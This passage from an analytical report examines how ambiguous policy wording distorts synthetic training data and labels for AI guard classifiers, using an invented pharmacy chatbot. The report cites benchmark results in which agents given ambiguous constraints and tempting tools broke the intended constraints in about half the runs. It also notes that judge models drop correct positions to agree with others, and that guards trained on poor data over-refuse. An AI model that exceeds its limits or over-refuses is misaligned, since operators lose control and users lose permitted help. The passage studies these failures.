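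A pipeline may also have only one reader. De Bruijn and Dekkers found the ambiguities in Project X by comparing what three people had written down. An operator who sends a million requests to the same model does not get a million independent interpretations of the policy to compare. Mazza and Levi's pair of debating judges is a partial exception.

Finally, the engineers in Ribeiro and Berry's three projects had taken part in inspections and discussions together, and Ribeiro and Berry think this was enough for the engineers to reach the same interpretations. A generator has not been through any such process with the pharmacy's manager.

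None of these remedies would take long to add. The workshops for Project X took less than 40 minutes per requirement, so a policy as short as the pharmacy's might need only one meeting. But somebody first has to notice that the policy is ambiguous. If the manager doesn't, perhaps the generator could detect the ambiguity.

### Whether language models recognise ambiguity

A model may be unable to tell that a sentence is ambiguous, or it may be able to tell when asked but never mention it unprompted.

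In 2023, even the best models did poorly when asked to spell out the meanings of an ambiguous sentence. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 sentence pairs with linguists' notes on what each could mean. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" could express a worry or break bad news. The researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that an example was ambiguous and asked it to write out the meanings. Human judges accepted 32% of its answers, compared with 90% of the linguists'.

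That score is now out of date, but Liu and colleagues' results from human participants are still useful. Nine online workers labelled each ambiguous example, with only one label allowed per worker, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. When the workers then saw the possible meanings, they accepted the correct ones 97% of the time and a decoy with similar wording 47% of the time. Some workers may have noticed the ambiguity earlier but had no way to say so. Still, the result suggests that people can easily recognise a second meaning once somebody points it out.

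More recent models are better at recognizing ambiguity when asked about it, but they rarely point it out otherwise. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a character in several films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When simply asked to answer, they almost always did, and even the models most likely to ask a clarifying question did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

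Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but don't show it. This probably overstates the models' ability, because most of them were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. A model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will catch most real ambiguities even if it can't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The models were also old when the paper appeared (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were among the newest).

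When the researchers supplied background passages with a question, the models asked for clarification even less often and became more likely to call the question clear, whether or not it was. Adding pages of detail to a policy might similarly make a generator less likely to ask about the parts that are still ambiguous, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Whether they ask or guess

Two studies from 2026 tested models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each one ambiguous, or left that information out. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Their results resemble those of the Tamagotchi experiment, with one important exception.

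| What was unclear | Raised when ambiguous | Raised when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Toy requirements, student teams (Kamsties and colleagues) | 14% | 39% |
| Goal, AI agents (Huang and colleagues) | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context, AI agents (Huang and colleagues) | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, AI agents (Huang and colleagues) | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The student figures are shares of the known defects, while the agent figures are shares of runs in which the agent asked at least one question, so only the pattern is comparable. Like the students, the agents asked more often about missing goals and context than about ambiguous ones, but they hardly ever asked about constraints, whether missing or ambiguous. This makes sense for missing constraints, since an agent has to know the goal to finish a task but can easily finish it without knowing what to avoid.

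A guard's policy consists largely of constraints. In one of the benchmark's scheduling tasks, the instructions banned "clearly secret" material but described some profile tools as resources for the job, so it was unclear whether the agent could use them. With ambiguous constraints like this, agents completed 72.3% of runs, almost as many as the 77.0% they completed with full instructions. But they kept to the intended constraints in only 46.6% of runs, compared with 98.7% with full instructions. Checking only whether agents completed the work would have revealed little of this problem. The tasks included tools designed to tempt agents into breaking the constraints, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer violations.

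The second study suggests that agents ask when they have something specific to ask about. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and varied how clear the instructions were. Agents asked more often as it became less clear which object they should act on. They did not ask steadily more often as the intended action became vaguer. One agent's rate of asking rose from 30% to 63%, then fell to 50% for the vaguest instructions. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is missing, the agent has an obvious question to ask (which branch?), but a vague intention gives it nothing concrete to ask.

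If that's right, a model reading the pharmacy's policy would be more likely to flag uncertainty about who "they" are than about what counts as "health advice". It would be least likely to flag vagueness, which was the most common type of ambiguity in Project X.

In these tests, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct when the instructions named the target precisely. When agents guessed at the least certain targets, only 8.6% of runs were fully correct.

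How often a language model asks for clarification varies with the model and the harness, though. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, and the same model asked three times as often in one harness as in another. Training also helps. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when clarification is worthwhile, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions in a test set. It was right 84% of the time about whether an instruction needed clarifying, so it wasn't simply asking about everything.

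### Models as interpreters of legal text

Some US judges have consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. In one case, a judge asked what "landscaping" means, because a contractor's insurance covered only that kind of work. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are reliable enough for this by putting 138 invented insurance disputes to 15 models. Each question was phrased in nine ways, for example by asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". These slight changes could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who had considered the same disputes.

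The comparison is a little unfair, because the people could answer "can't decide" while the models had to choose. Most of the models were also open-weight, and GPT-4 was the only commercial one. Even so, the study shows a weakness in judging a labeller by its consistency. An operator who uses one prompt template throughout might get perfectly consistent labels that a slightly different template would have reversed.

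In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) raise a different objection that would apply even if models guessed as well as people do. Some terms have several legitimate meanings, and somebody ought to choose between them openly. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from a chatbot hides this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful, but they object when this replaces a process in which identifiable people give reasons that others can challenge.

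The stakes are lower for a pharmacy's chatbot than for a school library, but the objection also applies to the pharmacy when its manager has no particular meaning in mind.

### How far the human findings carry over

None of these experiments had a model write or label training data from a policy, so the comparison with human readers is indirect. Still, the main finding, that people usually settle on one meaning and continue without mentioning any other, seems to apply to models too. The reassuring results from software projects apply much less well, because they depended on workshops, discussions and shared experience that a pipeline lacks unless the operator adds them.

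Missing information got more attention than ambiguous information when it concerned agents' goals or context, but not when it concerned constraints. An operator therefore shouldn't expect a generator to point out a missing age limit any more readily than an unclear "unless".

People find it hard to search for a meaning that hasn't occurred to them. Models may do better, since Su and Cardie's models often identified ambiguous questions when asked to. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes having a model give several answers, each with the interpretation behind it. An operator could adapt this by asking the generator to list each rule's possible meanings before it writes any examples. The list would probably include some false alarms, since models often call clear questions ambiguous, and the manager would have to sort through them.

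## How one reading shapes the synthetic examples and their labels

A generator's reading of the policy affects both the messages it writes and their labels. In most published pipelines, the software first picks a label, "block" or "allow", and then prompts the generator to write a message that should get that label.

### Writing a message to fit a label

BARRED is Mazza and Levi's method for training guards on an operator's own policy. It gives the generator a rule and a target verdict, and the generator writes a text that should get that verdict. Anthropic's pipeline also sets the label before the text, since each query starts from a category already marked harmful or harmless.

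Synthetic data is convenient for the operator because violations may be rare in real traffic, while a generator can produce as many as needed and nobody has to label them afterwards. However, each label records only the kind of example the software requested. Whether the text fits that label depends on how the generator interprets the policy.

Suppose that two generators read the pharmacy's "unless they ask for it" differently. On the narrow reading the policy forbids all health advice, and on the wide reading it allows advice that the customer requested. They might write these exchanges:

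| Reading | When told to write a "block" example | When told to write an "allow" example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A customer asks whether to take cough syrup with ibuprofen, and the chatbot answers | A customer asks when the shop closes |
| Wide | A customer asks about a delivery, and the chatbot adds that they should stop taking their blood-pressure tablets | A customer asks whether to take cough syrup with ibuprofen, and the chatbot answers |

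Both generators followed their instructions, and each set of examples is consistent. The two sets give the cough-syrup question opposite labels, and they also contain different messages. The narrow generator is unlikely to write exchanges in which the chatbot volunteers advice, because advice usually follows a question and the narrow reading blocks it whether or not the user asked. If the manager noticed the mistake later, flipping the labels on requested advice wouldn't be enough, because the training data would still contain hardly any of the unprompted advice that the guard should block.

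*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a guard pipeline from the bank JPMorgan Chase, labelled each synthetic query solely by what the generator was asked to write. It started from a few hundred harmless queries to each of two internal applications, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash-management product. A generator wrote queries meant to break the rule, and a second model, the discriminator, tried to tell them from the real ones. The discriminator's reasons were added to the generator's prompt to make the next batch more realistic. The discriminator never judged whether a query broke the rule, and every generated query entered the training set as unsafe and every real one as safe.

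If that generator misapplies the bank's definition of "off-topic" and writes an on-topic query, nothing in the loop corrects the query's off-topic label. Further rounds could make the problem worse because they push the generated queries to resemble real ones, all of which are harmless. The guards still beat a prompted GPT-5.2 on real queries that people had labelled. But the off-topic guard, whose rule is vaguer, reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over both labels) of only 0.66, compared with 0.92 for the prompt injection guard.

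Putting the label first isn't a mistake in itself. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a classifier for Portuguese legal communications whose developers required code to set the labels from a structured specification and the text to follow from that specification, "never the other way around". Someone still had to interpret the categories, but they recorded their interpretation as fixed rules that a colleague can read. If the pharmacy's labels came from a line of code such as "block if A or (H and not Q)", the manager could see which reading of "unless" the labels followed.

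A generator working from prose leaves no such record, and it may not follow the prose closely. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, an open-source toolkit from IBM, warn that a model told only to write "unsafe" examples will reflect its own safety training instead of the operator's policy. Their pipeline therefore builds the generator's prompt from a structured policy that lists what a reply may and may not contain. This gives the generator more guidance, but the entries are still ordinary sentences. One sample policy, on under-age drinking, bans "information that normalizes underage alcohol consumption", and the generator has to decide whether a history of beer in medieval households would count.

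### Why typical examples dominate

A generator told to write health advice is more likely to write about paracetamol doses than about whether a hot-water bottle is safe to sleep with. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of language models to favor the most common or prototypical responses over rarer ones that are equally valid.

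Part of the cause may be how developers train models on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers that the model was already likely to produce before this training, even over equally correct alternatives. Training on their choices then rewards conventional answers, and collecting more choices doesn't help. In the paper's experiments, however, some models produced outputs more varied than the target on some datasets.

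Let π(x) be the probability that the generator would block message x if asked to judge it. Suppose that blocked and allowed messages are equally common in real traffic and that the pipeline requests equal numbers of each. If the generator sampled faithfully, it would write each message about as often as customers send it. A borderline message with π = 0.5 would appear half the time under each label, and one could tell from the mixed labels that it was doubtful.

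Now suppose the generator overproduces typical examples, weighting each message under a label by the fourth power of how well it fits that label. The exponent is only for illustration. A clear case keeps a weight of 1. The doubtful message has a weight of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, under each of the two labels. Its total weight is 0.125, so it appears an eighth as often as an equally common clear case.

This applies only to messages that the generator is unsure about. If the generator reads "unless" narrowly, the cough-syrup question is a typical example of forbidden advice, with π close to 1. It could appear hundreds of times, always labelled "block". A preference for typical examples therefore leaves gaps where a policy is vague, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples that the generator has misread.

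Direct evidence that synthetic examples are too easy comes mainly from images. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that classifiers trained on real data recognised generated pictures more reliably than matching real ones, which suggests that the generated pictures were simplified instances of their class. However, people had picked the generated pictures by hand, about 50 for each method, and may have favoured clear ones.

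*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) found that classifiers trained on synthetic examples did worse on more subjective tasks, and on the more subjective examples within a task. One explanation it suggests is that the generated data lacked the range of real language. Another is that the "correct" label for a subjective example is often just a majority vote. The models are old, but the second explanation doesn't depend on how good the generator is.

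### Asking for borderline cases

An obvious remedy is to ask for harder examples. *Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (2024) had a model invent challenging boundary cases for a classification prompt, tested the prompt on them, and used the mistakes to rewrite the prompt until it matched what the user wanted. BARRED uses boundary cases as training data. Its instructions specify "a challenging boundary case, rather than a trivial one" that would stress-test a smart classifier.

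This should bring in more messages from the region where the policy is vague. It also makes the requested label less reliable, because the examples are meant to fall close to a line whose position the generator has to infer from vague wording. *LiBaGS* (2026), a method for choosing synthetic examples near a classifier's boundary, gives less weight to the generator's label as an example gets closer to the line and mixes in probabilities from a separate scoring model, so that an example might count as 60% one class and 40% the other. But LiBaGS trains the scoring model on real labelled data, which the pharmacy doesn't have before launch.

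Boundary prompts help much less with the other kinds of ambiguity, because the generator produces cases that are difficult under its own reading of the policy. On the narrow reading of "unless", difficult cases are messages that only just count as health advice, and whether the customer asked makes no difference. A boundary prompt therefore does not direct the generator to vary that detail, even though the dispute over "unless" depends entirely on it.

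### How BARRED checks its examples

BARRED starts from a written rule and a few unlabelled examples (20 for its health-advice task). A model first lists "dimensions", the aspects of a message that could affect its label, and then possible values for each. For health advice, one value was a reply that lists typical symptoms or affected body parts. The model also marks whether each value suits a positive example, a negative one or both, which can fix one reading of the rule before the model writes any messages.

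The generator then receives one of these values together with a target label and writes a text to match. An "advocate" defends the target label, and two judges give their own verdicts with reasons. One judge is instructed to favour recall, catching anything that might fall under the rule. The other is instructed to be strict and allow no interpretive leeway. If anyone disagrees, they see each other's arguments and vote again, with a warning not to change their votes automatically.

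An example enters the training set only if the debate ends with both judges agreeing on the target label. Otherwise the generator gets the failed text back with the objections and rewrites it, or the pipeline discards the example. The target label stays the same, so the generator changes the text until it fits the label. Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 training examples per task this way. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, proposed the dimensions, wrote the texts and played all the parts in the debate.

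A guard trained on debated examples reached an accuracy of 0.85 on a test set labelled by people, compared with 0.58 when the examples weren't verified. With "self-refine", where one model criticises and revises its own output, accuracy was 0.53, which would be close to chance if the test set was balanced. Mazza and Levi tested four tasks (health advice, privacy, repetition in conversations, and checking an AI agent's plans), but they don't identify the task behind these results in the table or the discussion of it, so it is hard to tell whether debate helps as much with a vague rule such as "health advice" as with a more mechanical one.

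Mazza and Levi conclude that the first drafts contain many wrong labels, and that a model reviewing its own work tends to reinforce its initial judgment. Having an opponent forces the model to deliberate. In over 30% of 1,350 debates on the plan-checking task, the judges agreed on a label other than the target, changed position or remained divided, which supports the view that they do more than approve what they receive.

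Research on debate as a way of answering questions is less favourable. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that models correcting themselves in isolation did better than copies of the same model debating without guidance, the reverse of BARRED's ranking. The two results may be compatible because BARRED gives its debaters opposing roles and its panel doesn't have to answer every question. If the judges can't agree, the pipeline can discard the example and lose only the compute used to generate it.

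### What happens to a disputed example

One of BARRED's published examples shows the checking at its best. The generator was asked for a conversation that did not break a rule about disclosing people's GPS locations. It wrote one in which a repair company's chatbot gave a customer the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges objected, and in the rewritten version the chatbot declined to share them and gave the locations of two service centres instead. The original was clearly mislabelled, since no sensible operator would have wanted it in the training data as an acceptable reply.

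In a plan-checking example, a plan meant to be valid relied on Wikipedia's programming interface, which wasn't on the agent's list of tools. One judge missed this at first but accepted the other's objection in the second round. The objection is open to some doubt, since the task itself had mentioned the interface as a way of verifying the result. Still, the judges were applying a fairly definite rule, and debate helped them apply it more carefully.

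In one health-advice example, the generator had to write a text that was *not* health advice. It produced a short account of infectious conjunctivitis, describing which kinds affect one eye or both and what the discharge looks like. One judge called the text advice on the grounds that these details could influence someone's health decisions. The other judge disagreed, and both kept their answers in the second round.

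A pharmacy might well want its chatbot to describe the symptoms of common infections, or it might fear that customers will diagnose themselves. BARRED's generator resolved the judges' disagreement over the symptoms by removing them. The new text says only that conjunctivitis affects the tissue lining the eyelids and covering the white of the eye, and names the main types. Hardly anyone would call that advice, so the new label is less likely to be wrong, but the example no longer teaches the guard anything about descriptions of symptoms.

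The dispute over the flu-vaccine explanation went the other way. The text stayed and the dissenting judge gave in, remarking that "both other agents" had called the text informational. One of those agents was the advocate, which defends the target label whatever the text contains, so its agreement was not evidence that the label was right. The judge also reasoned that advice normally implies something to act on. That definition is sensible and many operators would choose it, but the judge used it to decide what the operator's words meant without the operator's input.

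Agents in a debate may also give way without being convinced. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of models that had abandoned an answer to join the majority. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. When the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer, this was true of all four. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that agents which moved from a correct answer to an incorrect one tended to do so through superficial agreement. Both studies used questions with right answers. A contested case may not have one, but two judges who agree only in the second round are still weaker evidence of a clear rule than two who agreed from the start.

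### Which ambiguities the judges can notice

Giving the judges different levels of strictness is a good way to find vagueness. On a scale of how strongly a message counts as health advice, the judge that favors recall uses a low cut-off, t₁, and the strict judge uses a higher one, t₂, so they disagree only about messages between the two. Keeping only unanimous examples removes those messages, except where one judge changes its label to match the other's. The operator's own cut-off could easily lie between t₁ and t₂, in which case the remaining examples don't determine where the guard should place it.

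The judges' leniency or strictness doesn't help much with "unless they ask for it", because it affects how they treat borderline cases and doesn't settle how much of the rule the exception covers. Two copies of GPT-5-mini will probably parse the rule the same way. If both read the exception narrowly, they will approve the cough-syrup question as an example of forbidden advice in the first round, without debate.

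Judges that share a reading provide less evidence than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two responses and measured how far their mistakes coincided. They estimate the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at about 0.21, the ten judges were worth roughly 3.5 independent ones. Two judges trained identically except for a random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and on one of the datasets, varying the style of the prompt made no measurable difference.

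Even leading models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were right more than 90% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of leading ones increased the independent evidence, because the two groups made different mistakes.

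Hossain and colleagues studied preferences between responses, so we can't assume their figures apply to policy labels. But the formula shows that if every judge misreads a sentence in the same way, so that ρ is 1 for the affected messages, any number of judges provides no more information than one.

### How much agreement filters remove

Requiring judges to agree unanimously can remove a large share of the data. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) filtered generated examples for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With one judge, 16,147 examples survived. Requiring a second judge to agree cut this to 9,312, and a third to 6,438. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.1%, but the stricter filter removed 60% of the examples one judge had approved. The figures don't separate removed examples that had wrong labels from those that were open to more than one interpretation.

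IBM's pipeline also loses some examples near the policy's boundary, because it keeps only generated requests that a separate guard model rates as unsafe under the policy. Baracaldo and colleagues noticed that this removed harmless requests worded much like malicious ones. That was right for their purpose, since every request in the set was supposed to be a violation. An operator training a guard would want to keep those harmless requests, labeled "allow", because they show where the policy stops forbidding requests.

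*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) provides the best evidence that filters spare the hard cases. Chang and colleagues built test data for models that grade AI agents. They told an agent to behave well, passably or badly on some criterion, such as friendliness, and labelled the conversation with the better instructions as the better one. They then ran two judge models in turn and dropped any pair of conversations where either model disagreed with the label. When people checked 150 of the pairs, a majority agreed with 73.3% of the labels before filtering and 84.6% after it. Their confidence in their answers rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that filtering didn't make the data much easier.

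That inference is reasonable, and it gives reason to doubt that every agreement filter leaves only trivial examples. But confidence is an imperfect guide to whether a case is contested, because readers who have settled on one meaning without noticing another can be confident and still disagree.

The same figures also show that nearly half the pairs the filter removed had labels that people accepted. Before filtering, 110 of the 150 labels matched the human majority, and 88 of the 104 that remained did. The judges therefore removed 46 pairs, 22 of which had labels matching the majority. The second judge, which saw only the pairs the first had passed, removed ten, and people agreed with the label on eight of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that judges often reject correctly labelled examples because they interpret them differently.

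### Filtering out other people's standards

*YuFeng-XGuard*, a family of guards from Alibaba, shows the same problem in existing data. Its developers merged many public safety datasets and relabelled everything under one list of risk categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) acknowledges that each source had its own implicit safety standard, and that relabelling changed some examples from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The developers removed "a portion of these inconsistent samples, which constituted about 10% of the data". It is unclear whether the 10% refers to all the inconsistent samples or only those removed.

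The filter was meant to provide a more stable target for training, since a guard that learns from contradictory labels will make mistakes on ordinary messages as well as difficult ones. Some of the flipped labels were probably plain mistakes in the original datasets. Others must have reflected two groups of people applying different standards, which makes them good candidates for contested cases. Because the filter compares a new label with one made under a different standard, it can expose differences that wouldn't show up between two copies of GPT-5-mini with the same interpretation. BARRED's debate can only expose disagreements within one model's understanding of a rule.

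In another part of Alibaba's pipeline, meant to teach the guard to follow changing policies, a model writes new rules designed to keep or reverse an example's original label. The developers then show the model the example and the new rules again, without its first answer, and ask for a fresh judgment, because a model that writes a bad rule and applies it in one pass may invent a justification. A separate verifier checks this judgment, and the pipeline discards the example if the two disagree. The fresh judgment should catch texts that don't fit their intended label, but it can't catch a reading that the model holds both times.

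When they filter examples, both companies' pipelines identify those that two judges or two standards label differently, and BARRED also has the judges' written reasons. For the conjunctivitis text, those reasons come down to whether the chatbot may describe symptoms, a question that a pharmacy manager could answer in a minute. Neither pipeline sends such questions to the person who wrote the policy, though Mazza and Levi mention human feedback as a direction for future work.

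## What training does with a misread policy

Training fits a classifier to its labels, whatever reading of the policy produced them. Suppose the labels in the pharmacy's training set all consistently follow one reading. If the manager intended a different one, the guard will only learn the wrong rule more accurately from more examples labeled the same way.

### Why more data stops helping

Let T(x) be the label of message x under the training reading, the one that the generator and labeller used. Let I(x) be its label under the intended reading, and C(x) the verdict of the trained guard. Two shares of the messages that customers actually send then matter:

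D = share of messages with T(x) ≠ I(x)

e = share of messages with C(x) ≠ T(x)

D measures how much the misreading matters in practice, and e is the guard's error against the rule it was trained on. The operator cares about how often the guard's verdict differs from the one the manager wanted, which is the share of messages with C(x) ≠ I(x).

If the guard follows the training reading, it is wrong exactly where the two readings differ. If it departs from the training reading where the readings agree, it is also wrong. But if it departs from the training reading where the readings differ, it is right, because there are only two labels and the other one is the intended one. Write b for the share of messages where this lucky mistake happens. The error against the intended reading is

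(D − b) + (e − b) = D + e − 2b

Since b can't be negative or larger than the smaller of D and e, the error lies between |D − e| and D + e.

Suppose D is 6%. A guard trained on a small dataset might have an e of 5%, which puts its real error between 1% and 11%. With more data, e falls to 1% and the real error lies between 5% and 7%. If e reached zero, the real error would be exactly 6%.

The lower limit rises from 1% to 5% as training improves. A guard that has only partly learned the misreading can classify some messages correctly by accident, and further training makes it get those messages wrong. Such accidents could happen if the base model's concept of health advice was already closer to the manager's than to the labeller's, but an operator can't count on them. If the guard's mistakes are unrelated to the misreading, the error instead falls from 10.4% to 6.9%.

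Learning theory has a more general version of this limit. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) study training data in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. They prove an upper bound on the extra error that has two parts. The first shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the share of examples on which the best classifier for the noisy labels disagrees with the best classifier for the correct labels. In the pharmacy's case, this share is D. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method trained only on the noisy labels can avoid the second part in the worst case, and that with two labels at least half of it remains.

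More synthetic data may not reduce e. Because e is defined over real messages, it falls only if the new examples resemble what customers send.

D also has a single value only if the manager has an intended reading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes a similar point about a statistical method that corrects model-written labels using a sample of human ones. The method assumes that each text has one correct label, so it gives precise answers even when the category is unclear. The paper instead calculates a range that covers the possible ways of settling the unclear cases. If 6% of the pharmacy's traffic depends on a question the manager has never considered, we can say only that D will be between 0% and 6% once the manager decides.

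### The pharmacy's errors per 100,000 messages

This invented example shows how such an error affects customers when a policy's threshold is vague. Of every 100,000 messages, 80,000 have nothing to do with health. The other 20,000 are scored from 0 to 1 by how strongly they count as health advice, and their scores are spread evenly across that range. The manager would block everything above 0.6, which is 8,000 messages. The table shows what a perfectly trained guard (e = 0) does if the labeller used a different cut-off.

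| Labeller's cut-off | Messages blocked | Wrong blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

In the top and bottom rows, D is 6% and the guard is 94% accurate, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. With a cut-off of 0.3, 43% of its blocks are wrong, while with a cut-off of 0.9 it lets through three quarters of the messages it should stop. Random mistakes would include both kinds. If the guard also had an e of 1%, it would make between 5,000 and 7,000 errors in total.

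Misreading "unless they ask for it" could produce the same totals. If 6,000 of the messages ask for health advice and the manager meant to allow it, a guard trained on the narrow reading blocks all 6,000.

Adjusting the score at which a guard blocks doesn't repair much. A guard trained on a cut-off of 0.3 learns to give nearly the maximum score to every message well above 0.3, so its scores hardly distinguish a message at 0.5 from one at 0.7. Raising the blocking threshold mostly releases messages close to 0.3. It doesn't help with the misreading of "unless", because the guard scores the cough-syrup question as high as any other violation.

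Some pipelines make the classifier err towards blocking. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that simple prompts for unsafe examples often produce harmless ones, and that training on these leads to over-refusal.

### A labeller that switches readings

A labeller might also have no settled reading. Suppose that, for each contested example, it independently takes the wrong reading with probability q. Among many similar examples, a share of 1 − q then has the right label. The average cross-entropy loss on them is

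−(1 − q) log p − q log(1 − p)

where p is the guard's estimated probability of the right label. This loss is smallest when p = 1 − q.

If 40% of the training labels for contested messages are wrong (q = 40%), a well-trained guard gives the right label a probability of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it then classifies nearly all of those messages correctly. If q is 60%, the probability falls to 0.4, and the guard gets nearly all of the messages wrong.

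The number of examples matters because the guard in effect takes a majority vote among similar cases. If each label has a q = 40% chance of being wrong, the majority of 11 labels is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels about 98% of the time, so more data corrects this kind of error. At q = 60%, the majority is wrong at those same rates, and more data makes the guard worse.

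The tipping point is 50% only if the guard's threshold is 0.5. A cautious operator might block any message with an estimated probability of violation above 0.3. That guard will block a message the manager wants to allow if 40% of the labels for such messages are "block".

Experiments confirm that neural networks can tolerate a great deal of random noise in their training labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. It still recognised more than 90% of the digits. The network could even tolerate wrong labels skewed towards particular digits, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. But it needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 with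 ten random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

Digits are an easier case than a guard's labels because random errors spread over nine wrong answers, whereas a guard has only one. Zhu and colleagues show that with two labels, noise spread evenly over the examples does no lasting harm below 50%, but that performance collapses abruptly at that point.

They also tested their approach on photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, with 40% of the labels wrong. Their classifier was 95.7% accurate. They estimate that the labels pointed mainly to the wrong category for at most about 4% of the images. Only 6% of the labels for the pharmacy's guard are wrong, but they are all wrong in the same direction, so the guard can't be expected to exceed 94% accuracy. The tasks are too different to compare the two classifiers fairly, but the results show that the overall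 share of wrong labels is a poor guide to accuracy.

The rescue by majority depends on several assumptions, and a synthetic-data pipeline can break each of them.

Training can average out wrong labels only if they are independent. In Anthropic's pipeline, translations and paraphrases keep the label of the original, so one misreading of the policy can produce dozens of identical wrong labels. A labeller that applies one reading to a whole batch causes the same problem. A thousand examples may then contain only a few independent readings of the policy.

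The labeller's choice of reading must not be predictable from the message. Suppose the labeller reads "unless" narrowly whenever a customer names a medicine and broadly otherwise. Its labels might be wrong for 40% of requests overall, but they would be wrong for every request that names a medicine. The guard can learn that pattern, and will learn it better with more data.

Finally, the guard needs enough examples and capacity to learn the majority label without memorising the individual wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues warn that large networks trained directly on noisy labels often memorise them. They got better results by training only a simple classifier on features that another network had learned without those labels.

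### Whether models' labelling errors are random

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, which compared legal systems with AI training, suggests that a model told to "minimize harm" might switch unpredictably between counting only physical harm and including emotional and reputational harm. If the switches were independent and equally likely on every example, the guard would at least have a majority reading to learn from.

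The best recent measurements suggest consistent errors instead. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments as toxic or not, using the same definitions as human raters. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

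These errors were also repeatable. Haiku called 22% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% for the raters. Yet when Yue and Vance had it relabel a sample in a later batch, only 2.4% of its labels changed. An operator who checked for noise by running the labeller twice would see little sign of these errors. All seven language models in the study flagged "you" too often.

This bias may not affect the pharmacy, because Haiku didn't show it in conversations between people and chatbots. Yue and Vance also didn't train a guard on the labels, but a guard trained on them could reproduce the error, because a classifier can easily detect the word "you".

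Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, divide labelling errors differently. They treat errors caused by an ambiguous task as systematic, because people and models both tend to make them, and errors specific to a model as random. Their account of ambiguity fits a misread policy well. The claim that model-specific errors are random is hard to reconcile with Yue and Vance's results, since Haiku made an error that human raters largely avoided and made it in a very regular way.

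Evidence from social-media moderation suggests that a policy's wording may matter less than one would expect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that read text and images on the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and varied how detailed the instructions were. Between 95% and 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same.

This could mean that a brief policy is good enough, or that the models relied on their own ideas of what is acceptable, whatever the instructions said. Different models disagreed more, and tended to cite different rules of the same policy when they did. A change in 4% or 5% of decisions is not negligible, since it would affect 4,000 to 5,000 of every 100,000 messages in the pharmacy's traffic. Changing the amount of detail is also different from changing how "unless" is read.

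### When the data contain no contested cases

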